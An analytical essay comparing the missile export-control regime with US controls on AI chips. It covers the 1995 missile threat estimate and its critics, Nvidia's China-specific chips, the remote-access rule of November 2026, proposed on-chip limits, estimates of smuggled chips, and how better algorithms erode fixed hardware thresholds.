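In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to approve Category I sales of missiles as well as drones to certain partners, but it kept the presumption of denial. In September 2025 the second Trump administration decided to review exports of certain drones as it would exports of fighter aircraft, which removed the presumption for those drones. A bill in Congress would drop the presumption altogether for close allies.

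Karako thinks all this is too little. He credits the regime with doing "tremendous good" in its early years, when Western countries led in the technology and could concentrate on a few missile programs. Now, he says, it mainly hurts America's friends. He points out that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones when Russia invaded in February 2022 because American restrictions had kept better ones out of reach. He thinks refusing to sell also pushed Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own industries and slowed cooperation with Australia and Britain.

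His Turkish example counts against the American interpretation more than against the regime, since Turkey has been a member since 1997 and was able to build and sell drones under the same rules. It is also hard to know how much of the Turkish industry exists because of American refusals, as many governments want their own drones anyway. But Karako and Ford are right that when a buyer can go elsewhere, the buyer still gets a drone after a refusal, and a competitor gets the income to develop a better one.

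### The 1995 estimate and its critics

Intelligence forecasts are useful evidence because analysts had to commit to them before knowing the outcome. In November 1995 US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of missile threats over the next 15 years, to help the government decide whether North America needed missile defences. They predicted that no country other than the established nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile that could reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states.

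The CIA analysts reasoned partly from the assumption that the regime would continue to limit transfers significantly, despite some leaks. They credited it with helping to end missile programs in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, delaying those of Libya, India and Pakistan, and forcing buyers to spend more on secrecy. Libya had been trying to develop a short-range missile since the 1970s but had produced only unguided rockets.

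The same analysts acknowledged that the regime could not stop engineers from carrying their knowledge abroad, or block small components or most dual-use goods. They expected that a determined country could still buy a guidance system within five years, while developing one at home might take ten years or more. Most of them saw propulsion as the main obstacle, though some thought guidance was harder if foreign suppliers would not sell it.

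Congress had the estimate checked twice in 1996. GAO, the congressional audit office, criticised its methods in *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996). GAO found that the agencies had worded their main prediction as a certainty, which their own caveats did not support. They had also presented several assumptions as findings, including that the regime would continue to succeed. Richard Speier, who had helped negotiate the regime, worked with GAO to identify these assumptions. The agencies had also not explored alternative futures, such as one in which countries stopped honouring the regime.

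A panel of outside experts under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, issued its report that December. The unclassified version, the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), says the estimate places "too much of a burden" on the regime. The panel thought Russia and China held back ICBM technology mainly out of self-interest. It called it foolish to neglect Alaska and Hawaii, and wanted more attention to cruise missiles that an enemy might launch from ships.

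But the panel thought the main prediction was sound, and that the case for it was stronger than the agencies had made it seem. China had needed more than 20 years to develop an ICBM. A country that secretly obtained foreign hardware would still have to make the parts work together, then spend years on flight tests that outsiders could see. The panel therefore considered a new ICBM unlikely before 2010 "even taking into account the acquisition of foreign hardware and technical assistance."

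If the panel was right that the real barrier was the difficulty of the engineering, its prediction would come true even if the controls leaked, so a correct forecast is no evidence that the controls worked.

### What happened next

In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, gave a much more alarming view. Its nine members unanimously concluded in their *Executive Summary* that hostile countries were a growing missile threat to the United States. They wrote that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision to acquire such a capability", and Iraq within ten. The Clinton administration stood by the 1995 estimate, according to the Arms Control Association.

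The following month, North Korea launched its Taepo Dong 1 with a third stage that American intelligence had not known about. A new estimate in 1999, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, incorporated the commission's advice and was more pessimistic than the previous one.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 estimate | No new ICBM able to reach the 48 states or Canada by 2010 | Correct |
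| 1995 estimate, fastest case | North Korean ICBM "as early as 2010" | First flight tests in 2017 |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | North Korea and Iran able to within about five years of deciding, Iraq within ten | North Korea after 19 years; Iran's known missiles reach about 2,000 km; Iraq never |
| 1999 estimate | By 2015, a threat likely from North Korea, probable from Iran, possible from Iraq | None had flight-tested an ICBM by 2015 |

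The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* calls the commission "spectacularly wrong". In the commission's defence, its five-year forecast ran from a country's decision to acquire a long-range missile, and outsiders can't date a decision that a government keeps secret. But the commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran were already pursuing missiles that could threaten the United States, so anyone who read that in 1998 would have expected the first one in about 2003.

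North Korea tested the Hwasong-15 in 2017, 22 years after the estimate and seven years after its forecast period ended. American officials had not foreseen how quickly the last steps would come, according to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides*. In their defence, Good Authority, a political science site, points out that warnings from decades earlier had been about right on when the threat would arrive.

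The controls may account for some of those 22 years. North Korea tested its Nodong missile in May 1993 and its first ICBM 24 years later. China took a similar time, 20-odd years, before the regime existed. China had far more resources, so the similar pace could mean that the controls barely slowed North Korea. But North Korea had decades of later technology to draw on and a Soviet design to copy, so without the controls it might have tested an ICBM much sooner.

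## Controls on AI accelerators and interconnect

Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators with fast links between them, so a few smuggled chips are not enough, whereas a few smuggled gyroscopes can advance a missile program. American chip controls therefore try to limit how much computing power China can gather. The US government introduced these rules in October 2022 and has already tightened, loosened and tightened them again.

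### Why training takes many linked chips

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps as computers process large amounts of data. Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024, has 389 billion parameters. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store its value, its latest correction and a record of earlier corrections, which comes to 6.2 terabytes for the whole model. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Tencent used Nvidia's H20, an accelerator with 96 gigabytes of memory. Tencent therefore needed at least 65 chips just to hold the model during training.

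Training Hunyuan-Large in a reasonable time required many H20 chips. The model uses 52 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter in use for each fragment, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. One H20 running at 40 percent of its rated speed would take more than a thousand years, while 4,000 of them would take three or four months.

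The chips also have to exchange results, because each works on only part of the model or part of the data. Suppose a chip has to move 400 GB between training steps, which is one 16-bit number for each of 200 billion parameters. This takes 0.67 seconds over a 600 GB/s link and 1 second over a 400 GB/s link. If the calculations in each step take 2 seconds, the slower link lengthens the step from 2.67 to 3 seconds. A 60-day training run then takes about 67 days, so the slower link delays the model but doesn't prevent the company from training it.

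Engineers can shrink even that penalty by overlapping calculation and communication, so that a chip sends one batch of results while it calculates the next. With complete overlap, the transfer over either link fits within the 2 seconds of calculation, so the slower link adds no time. If only half of each transfer can overlap, the step takes 2.5 seconds with the slower link instead of 2.33, a penalty of 7 percent. Engineers can also send less data. With 8-bit numbers, the chip moves 200 GB, which takes half a second over the slower link. If the chips work through four batches of data before each exchange, the penalty falls to about 4 percent even without any overlap.

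The effect of a limit on interconnect speed also depends on how engineers divide the work among chips. Accelerators are usually grouped eight to a server, where very fast links connect them. A slower network connects the servers and gives each chip perhaps 50 GB/s. The same 400 GB would take 8 seconds to cross that network, so engineers assign the work that requires the most data exchange to chips in the same server. A limit on the fast links does not change the speed of the slower network.

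### The 2022 limits and Nvidia's slower links

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses dual-use exports. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export an accelerator to China if the chip had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips totalling at least 600 GB/s. The bandwidth total counted both directions and excluded ordinary memory. The bureau would normally refuse the licence.

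The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 156 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, both of which give a score of 4,992. Its interconnect runs at 600 GB/s, so the chip narrowly met both thresholds.

The bureau's reasons were largely military. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, and it restricted the machines that make advanced chips and the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories.

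The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to bring a chip below only one of them. It cut the A100's links to 400 GB/s, left its performance score unchanged, and sold the chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the faster H100 to make the H800. The cut had to be permanent, because the rule covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the faster links.

The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers overlapped nearly all the communication with calculation, much as in the idealised example, but they had to set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. Some of that work would have been necessary with H100s as well. The slower links therefore required extra engineering effort and took up at most about 15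 percent of the processing units.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security had reached the same view a year before DeepSeek-V3 appeared, saying in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as controlled ones. The new rule dropped link speed as a test, as the National Law Review pointed out, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence.

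It also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones. For example, three 280 mm² chips that each score 1,700 would together outperform an A100, though each would score far below 4,800. Each would have a density of 6.1, so the rule covered them, as it did any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Companies could sell a second group of chips, below these limits, to China if they notified the bureau and it raised no objection within 25 days. A chip with a score just below 2,400 needed a density below 3.2 to fall outside both groups.

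Nvidia's H20 has a total processing performance of 2,368, which is 15 percent of the H100's, and a performance density of about 2.9. But Nvidia could now give it the full 900 GB/s links and more memory than a standard H100.

| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since 2022 |
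| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licences possible since January 2026 |

The H20 computes much more slowly than the H800. Matching the computing speed of 2,048 H800s would take nearly 14,000 H20s, plus the electricity and networking to run them. The difference is smaller when running a trained model, because how fast a chip reads its memory often matters more than how fast it computes, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100.

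The bureau gave almost no notice of the 2022 rule because, as it later explained, a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. But Chinese companies could still legally buy A800s and H800s until the second rule in late 2023, and those chips can be used to train models for several years after purchase.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also found that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using controlled chips in data centres outside China. It therefore extended the licence requirement to countries on three existing American lists, which cover national security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes. It would usually approve sales to countries not under an arms embargo, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in a country that was. The rule still did not cover renting computing time on a chip in another country,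 and the bureau asked cloud companies how it might regulate that.

### From refusal to case-by-case sales

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts of the old guidance still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

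Policy on sales to China itself changed direction twice in 2025. In April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra reports. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's performance score.

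The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. AMD's chip comes in just under both figures. Exporters must state the speed of a chip's links, which was a deciding factor in 2022, but the rule sets no limit on it.

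Under the conditions, a company may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

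It was unclear whether China wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was rejecting them (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). A government that wants to grow its own chip industry has reason to refuse imports even when its AI companies would like them.

### The rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia without importing them. Republican congressman Michael Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports therefore gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House has passed Lawler's bill to extend the controls to remote access.

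The administration acted first, on 16 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that was serving such customers before the rule took effect on 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

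Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined performance score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s or H200s, counted across all data centres linked to work as one. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 had a combined score of about 32 million, so renting one like it would now require a licence. But a company could repeat the training in about five months with 750 H100s, just under the threshold. It could also rent 750 chips at each of several unconnected sites and run separate jobs on them. The rule slows a single large training run much more than it limits the total computing power a company can rent.

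The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers more likely than most countries to re-export chips. American companies that operate there are exempt if the shipments are reported. Another exemption covers the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. This exemption may be hard to enforce, because the same accelerators can train a language model and an inspector would have to look at the software to tell which they were being used for.

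Foreign policy affected the timing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau issues it. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips and that US officials suspect of diverting some to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not. Trump attributed the disagreement to different views about how friendly to be with China. Megaspeed says it complies with all export laws.

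### Controls that exist only as proposals

All the rules so far depend on what companies know and report about their customers. Several proposals would instead build the limit into the chip. In 2023 the bureau asked the public for technical methods to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described two such methods in January 2024.

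One of the proposed mechanisms is called a fixed set. The manufacturer would give a group of chips matching cryptographic keys, and each chip would use its fast links only with others in the group. A buyer could run models on a server of eight chips but could not join a thousand servers into a training cluster at full speed. The chips would still need an ordinary network connection to be useful, and engineers would try to train over it. At 50 GB/s, the 400 GB exchange from the earlier example takes 8 seconds, and at 1 GB/s it takes almost seven minutes. The method could therefore stop large-scale training only if it limited the outside connection to a very low speed, which would also make the chips worse for legitimate customers.

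The other proposed design was a licence enforced by the chip itself. The chip would count its own operations and stop or slow down once it had used up an allowance, until the owner loaded a new digital licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. A smuggled chip would eventually become useless. Unlike an export ban, this would affect chips that have already left the country. But anyone who held the signing keys, including a thief, could switch off other people's data centres. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Foreign customers would have much stronger grounds for complaint if the chips had a built-in off switch.

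Nvidia's gaming chips show how such a lock might fail. Nvidia's driver software stops the RTX 4090 from exchanging data directly with other 4090s. In June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. released modified drivers that restored direct exchange, as Gupta and colleagues describe. A lock in the chip's circuits would be harder to remove, but a well-funded owner with physical possession of the chip has years to work on it.

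Tracking where chips go is closer to becoming law. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips so that buyers can't divert them. Other Senate bills would let Congress review licences for China and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, but installation is optional, so smugglers would not install it.

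International agreements are the furthest from being adopted. The most detailed is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published in November 2025. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that Hunyuan-Large would have broken in 2024. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about a fiftieth of the threshold in the November 2026 rule, would have to be in a monitored facility. Chips in different places would count as a single cluster if the connection between them exceeded 25 gigabits per second, or about 3 GB/s. At that speed, the 400 GB exchange takes more than two minutes.

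No government has signed this treaty, and no American rule requires a fixed set or a licence enforced on the chip.

### How much computing power China has

The research group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The group could identify only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide what they own. It also counted machines by location, so China's share excludes whatever Chinese companies rent abroad.

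China gets its computing power from chips it buys legally, smuggles, makes and rents. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s, its main Chinese product, in China in 2024. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips that year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all as fast as an H100, their combined score would be 2.2 billion, against 2.4 billion for the million H20s. Smuggling would then have given China about as much computing power as legal H20 sales. At the low end of the range it would have added little, and nobody has narrowed the range much.

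Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of accelerators, could make no more than 200,000 that year. If all of them were its best model, the Ascend 910C, they would add about another 2.4 billion. Kessler had reason to give a low number, since his office runs the controls, and some outside estimates were several times higher. Part of the difference comes from Huawei's stock of dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. CSIS reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei through a front company. Each 910C needs two, so Huawei could assemble about a million accelerators without making any dies in China. The November 2026 rule narrows this route by making it harder for some designers to show foreign factories that their chips fall outside the controls.

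Chinese models trail American ones by less than one would expect from these numbers. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that since 2023 the best Chinese models had reached a given level of ability about seven months after the best American ones on average, with gaps ranging from four months to more than a year. Companies that follow need less computing power than the company that got there first, because they can learn from published methods and the leading models' answers, and they know in advance that a result is possible. Test scores are also a poor measure of how many users a company can serve, which a chip shortage may affect more.

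### The case that the controls leak

Gupta and colleagues argued in late 2024 that hardware controls were futile. Part of their evidence came from the code that Tencent published with its models. The training script for Hunyuan-Large used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips. It stored numbers in a format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and it switched on direct data exchange between chips in different servers, which Nvidia limits to its data-centre products. These details narrowed the possibilities to a few modern accelerators, and Tencent named the H20 in its own notes. The script also joined eight chips per server over a fast network, so Tencent was building the kind of large cluster that the controls were supposed to prevent.

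They also found that Tencent's researchers had used restricted chips. The notes for an image generator released in May 2024 mention A100s, and a team that had worked on a Tencent video-game model reported using eight H100s. They write that Chinese companies get such chips by stockpiling them before a ban, buying them from smugglers or through subsidiaries, or renting them. Two blacklisted companies, iFlytek and SenseTime, had used A100s through a cloud provider.

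This evidence is weaker than "futility" implies. Tencent bought its H20s legally, so Hunyuan-Large shows that the government set the threshold high enough to permit serious training, and it could have set it lower. Tencent may have bought the A100s before October 2022, and eight H100s are only enough to fill one server. Hunyuan-Large was compared with other openly released models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, not with the best models American companies were selling.

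The paper also says that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but by the official score it offers less than a sixth. Tencent was therefore working under a much larger disadvantage than the paper implies, which makes its engineering more impressive. Better software gets more out of a slow chip, as Gupta and colleagues stress, but American companies can use most of the same techniques on fast chips.

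Their warning about rented chips has held up best. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department's failure to replace the abandoned Biden rule had by November 2026 allowed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed alone. At about $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would buy 300,000 accelerators, twice the middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Some of the deals may not have led to deliveries, and it is unclear how many of the chips went to China and how many stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to use remotely.

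### The case that they bind

The same trade is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. A company that could buy all the accelerators it wanted at home would have little reason to rent them in Malaysia, where it pays a middleman and a foreign government can cut it off. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the chip ban was a bigger problem for the company than money. A Chinese executive might exaggerate the problem to win sympathy or subsidies, but DeepSeek's engineers would probably not have given up 15 percent of their processing units if chips had been plentiful.

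China's reported refusal of the H200 suggests that its chip shortage is not desperate. If it were, Beijing would presumably have accepted a chip with nearly seven times the H20's performance, even with the fee. Beijing may have cared more about protecting Huawei's market than about its AI companies' needs, or it may have known that those companies could rent similar chips abroad.

The November 2026 rule could help settle this, because it closes much of that alternative. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expects it to affect China far more than blacklisting a single company would. If she is right, Chinese companies should become more eager to buy H200s, and their models should fall further behind. But most models released in early 2027 will have finished training before the February deadline for existing data centres, so any effect on the seven-month gap will appear later.

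## How far the missile record applies to AI chips

American controls on AI chips are only four years old, and the US government has revised them too often for any one version to have a long record. Writers on AI policy therefore look to older technologies for guidance, though seldom to missiles. A RAND report, for example, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

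### Chips as uranium

Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would set safety rules for training the largest models and check that governments enforced them. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that passed its checks, and a country that failed could improve its rules and try again. Belfield names the MTCR in a footnote as one of several similar agreements. He prefers the nuclear model because AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and possible to track.

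Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium by licensing each sale, requiring notice of every resale, inspecting data centres and installing tamper-evident cameras in them. But they aim these controls at terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance.

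In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that selling H200s to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison lunacy and said China already had the chips it needed for major AI work. Both men have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and Nvidia wants to sell to them. In the missile regime's terms, a chip is more like a propellant mixer than a finished missile, because it is a machine that can make the product repeatedly and has many lawful uses.

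AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison. It argues that a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, while AI has no ingredient that a few countries can withhold so completely. Smugglers already move chips, other countries can learn to make them, and better software reduces the number needed. AI also becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a country's first bomb changes its position at once. The article concludes that export controls can only gain time.

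These are good objections to the nuclear comparison, but they are much weaker against a comparison with missiles. No missile part is as indispensable as plutonium. A builder who can't get the best steel uses heavier steel and accepts a shorter range, and a company that can't get H100s uses a larger number of slower chips. The missile record is therefore the better guide to chip controls. It is also less encouraging, since about 30 countries have ballistic missiles and only nine have nuclear weapons.

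Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that AI systems contain no distinctive hardware that governments could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. This objection applies to both comparisons. Belfield's figures partly answer it. He and his co-authors estimated that the best AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. An export official can therefore tell a data-centre accelerator from a laptop processor but, as with a gyroscope, cannot tell how the buyer will use the accelerator.

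### Six features compared

| Feature | Missile components | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Several for most items, some outside the regime | One or a few companies at many stages |
| Home production | Hard, but many countries have managed it | Harder, though China makes some |
| Civilian market | Small for specialised parts, large for dual-use goods | Very large |
| Ageing | Slow | Fast |
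| Units needed | One set for each missile | Thousands to train a large model, a few to run it |
| Detecting use | Flight tests are visible | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |

The small number of suppliers favours the chip controls. Each dual-use item on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024. A few governments can therefore block most sales if they agree. They can also slow a country's efforts to build its own chip industry, because it needs this equipment first. Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away.

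The size of the civilian market, however, makes AI chips harder to control. The trade in AI chips is now far larger than the aircraft trade that the missile regime's founders thought too big to control. Each time a government refuses an export, the seller loses a lot of money, which gives companies a strong reason to lobby for exceptions.

Missiles age slowly, so a Scud that flew 300 km in 1987 would still threaten a city 300 km away. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. By the American performance score, an H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100, so 10,000 A100s have the computing speed of only about 3,200 H100s. The old chips still work, but a company using them pays more for electricity and networking than its rivals do. A chip embargo can therefore hurt more with each generation, as long as the target can't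 produce equally good chips itself.

Training also takes many chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that GPT-4 took about 25,000 and says that a single leading model might need millions by 2030. Suppose customs officers stop one parcel in ten. A missile builder who needs one parcel of gyroscopes will get it nine times out of ten. Smugglers who need 25,000 chips, at 64 to a parcel, must send about 390 parcels and can expect to lose 39. They are almost certain to be noticed, but they can make up the loss by ordering 11 percent more chips, unless investigators use the first seizures to break up the whole network.

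A new long-range missile needs flight tests, which foreign governments can detect. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because it gives off heat and uses a lot of power. Belfield expects that a leading training run in 2030 might use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But smaller runs are hard to tell from ordinary businesses by their power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that training BLOOM, a large open language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kWh a day. This is an average of 150 kW, roughly the load of a supermarket.

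### Copying a trained model

Every missile needs its own motor, casing and guidance set, however many copies of the drawings exist. But a trained model is a file that can be copied. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large takes up 778 GB at two bytes per parameter, and anyone with a gigabit connection could copy it in under two hours.

Running the copy takes some chips, but far fewer than training the model did. In that form, the model fits in the memory of nine H20s, while Tencent probably used thousands to train it. Producing a fragment of text also takes only about a third as many operations as training on one. Tencent trained the model on about 7 trillion fragments, so someone with a copy could generate about 21 trillion before using as much computing power as the training did.

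A lack of tacit knowledge probably slowed India's work on its cryogenic engine, but it does not stop a thief from using a copied AI model, which works as well for the thief as for the company that trained it. The thief still lacks the experience to train the next model.

Many companies publish the file of their model's parameters (known as weights) for anyone to download. A competitor can also imitate a model without the file by training its own model on the other's answers, a method called distillation. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies for "industrial-scale distillation attacks", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). The White House's top science official accused the Chinese startup Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model from Anthropic's in this way, and said the company had probably used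 Nvidia chips.

Khlaaf and colleagues consider limits on releasing weights futile, partly because attackers can extract parameters and training data through a model's public interface. That conclusion seems too strong for the largest models, because distillation produces an imitation rather than an exact copy, and the imitator still needs chips to train it.

Governments have little experience of controlling files like these. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says the closest precedent is a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement on arms and dual-use goods, to add "intrusion software" to its control list. China may go further. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes a plan to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of China's most advanced models while still letting them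 use the models online. Neither approach would control weights that are already public, and the missile regime has the same limit because it exempts technology in the public domain.

Chips still matter after a model has been copied, because they determine how much work it can do. One set of chips can serve many users at a time, but a government that wants millions of AI agents working at once needs a great many chips, just as it needs many motors to build many missiles.

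### Renting across a border

A gyroscope has to be shipped because it flies in the missile, but an engineer in Shanghai can train a model on an AI chip that stays in Malaysia. The training data can be sent over a network without passing through customs. At about four bytes per token, Hunyuan-Large's training text comes to 28 terabytes, which would take just over six hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

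The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how customers accumulate and use computing power over time. Such limits are more like bank regulation than cargo inspection, because a data-centre company has to find out who its customers really are, and a customer it turns away can split the work among several other companies.

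Monitoring software can help with this, but less than its accuracy suggests. Ansari reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from readings such as power use and network traffic. If such a program misclassified 5 percent of jobs of every kind, and 100 of 10,000 jobs were restricted training runs, it would flag 95 of those runs and 495 other jobs. Only about one in six flagged jobs would be a restricted run. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work.

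A data centre that rents out AI chips can cut off a tenant in minutes, even halfway through a training run, whereas an embargo could not take back the missile parts that Argentina already had. A government that knows who the tenants are therefore has more control over rented chips than over exported ones, which is a reason to license some rentals instead of treating them all as loopholes.

Some engineers want to build similar control into the chips that companies sell. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that would let a foreign buyer prove it was complying with the conditions of an export licence. But Ansari cites an estimate that meters on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work began now, the meters would not be widespread until between 2032 and 2034,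 and chip production may be less concentrated by then.

### Better algorithms and fixed limits

Under the rocket equation, a missile needs the same performance today as it did in 1987. The missile threshold has become less effective because parts such as motion sensors became cheap, not because missiles need fewer of them. An AI developer, by contrast, may need fewer chips each year to get the same result.

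If a task needs N chips today, the limit is L chips, and better methods halve the number needed every h years, the task falls below the limit after h × log₂(N/L) years. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres applies from about 760 H100s. If a training run needs 6,080 now, eight times as many, and the requirement halves every year, the run will fall below the limit in three years. Cutting the limit to 380 chips would gain only one more year. The one-year halving time is only an illustration, but at any steady rate of improvement, halving the limit delays the crossing by just one halving time, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to keep the same task covered.

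Khlaaf and colleagues argue that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do, because developers have matched the performance of existing large models with much less of it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly lists better algorithms, along with weak enforcement and a growing grey market, among the reasons chips will not stay a chokepoint.

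But the leaders can use better algorithms too. Ansari writes that the computing power used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a company that started level with the leaders but could not add chips would have a quarter of their computing power after one year and a sixteenth after two. If both sides had the same methods, the company would fall further behind each year, even as its own models improved.

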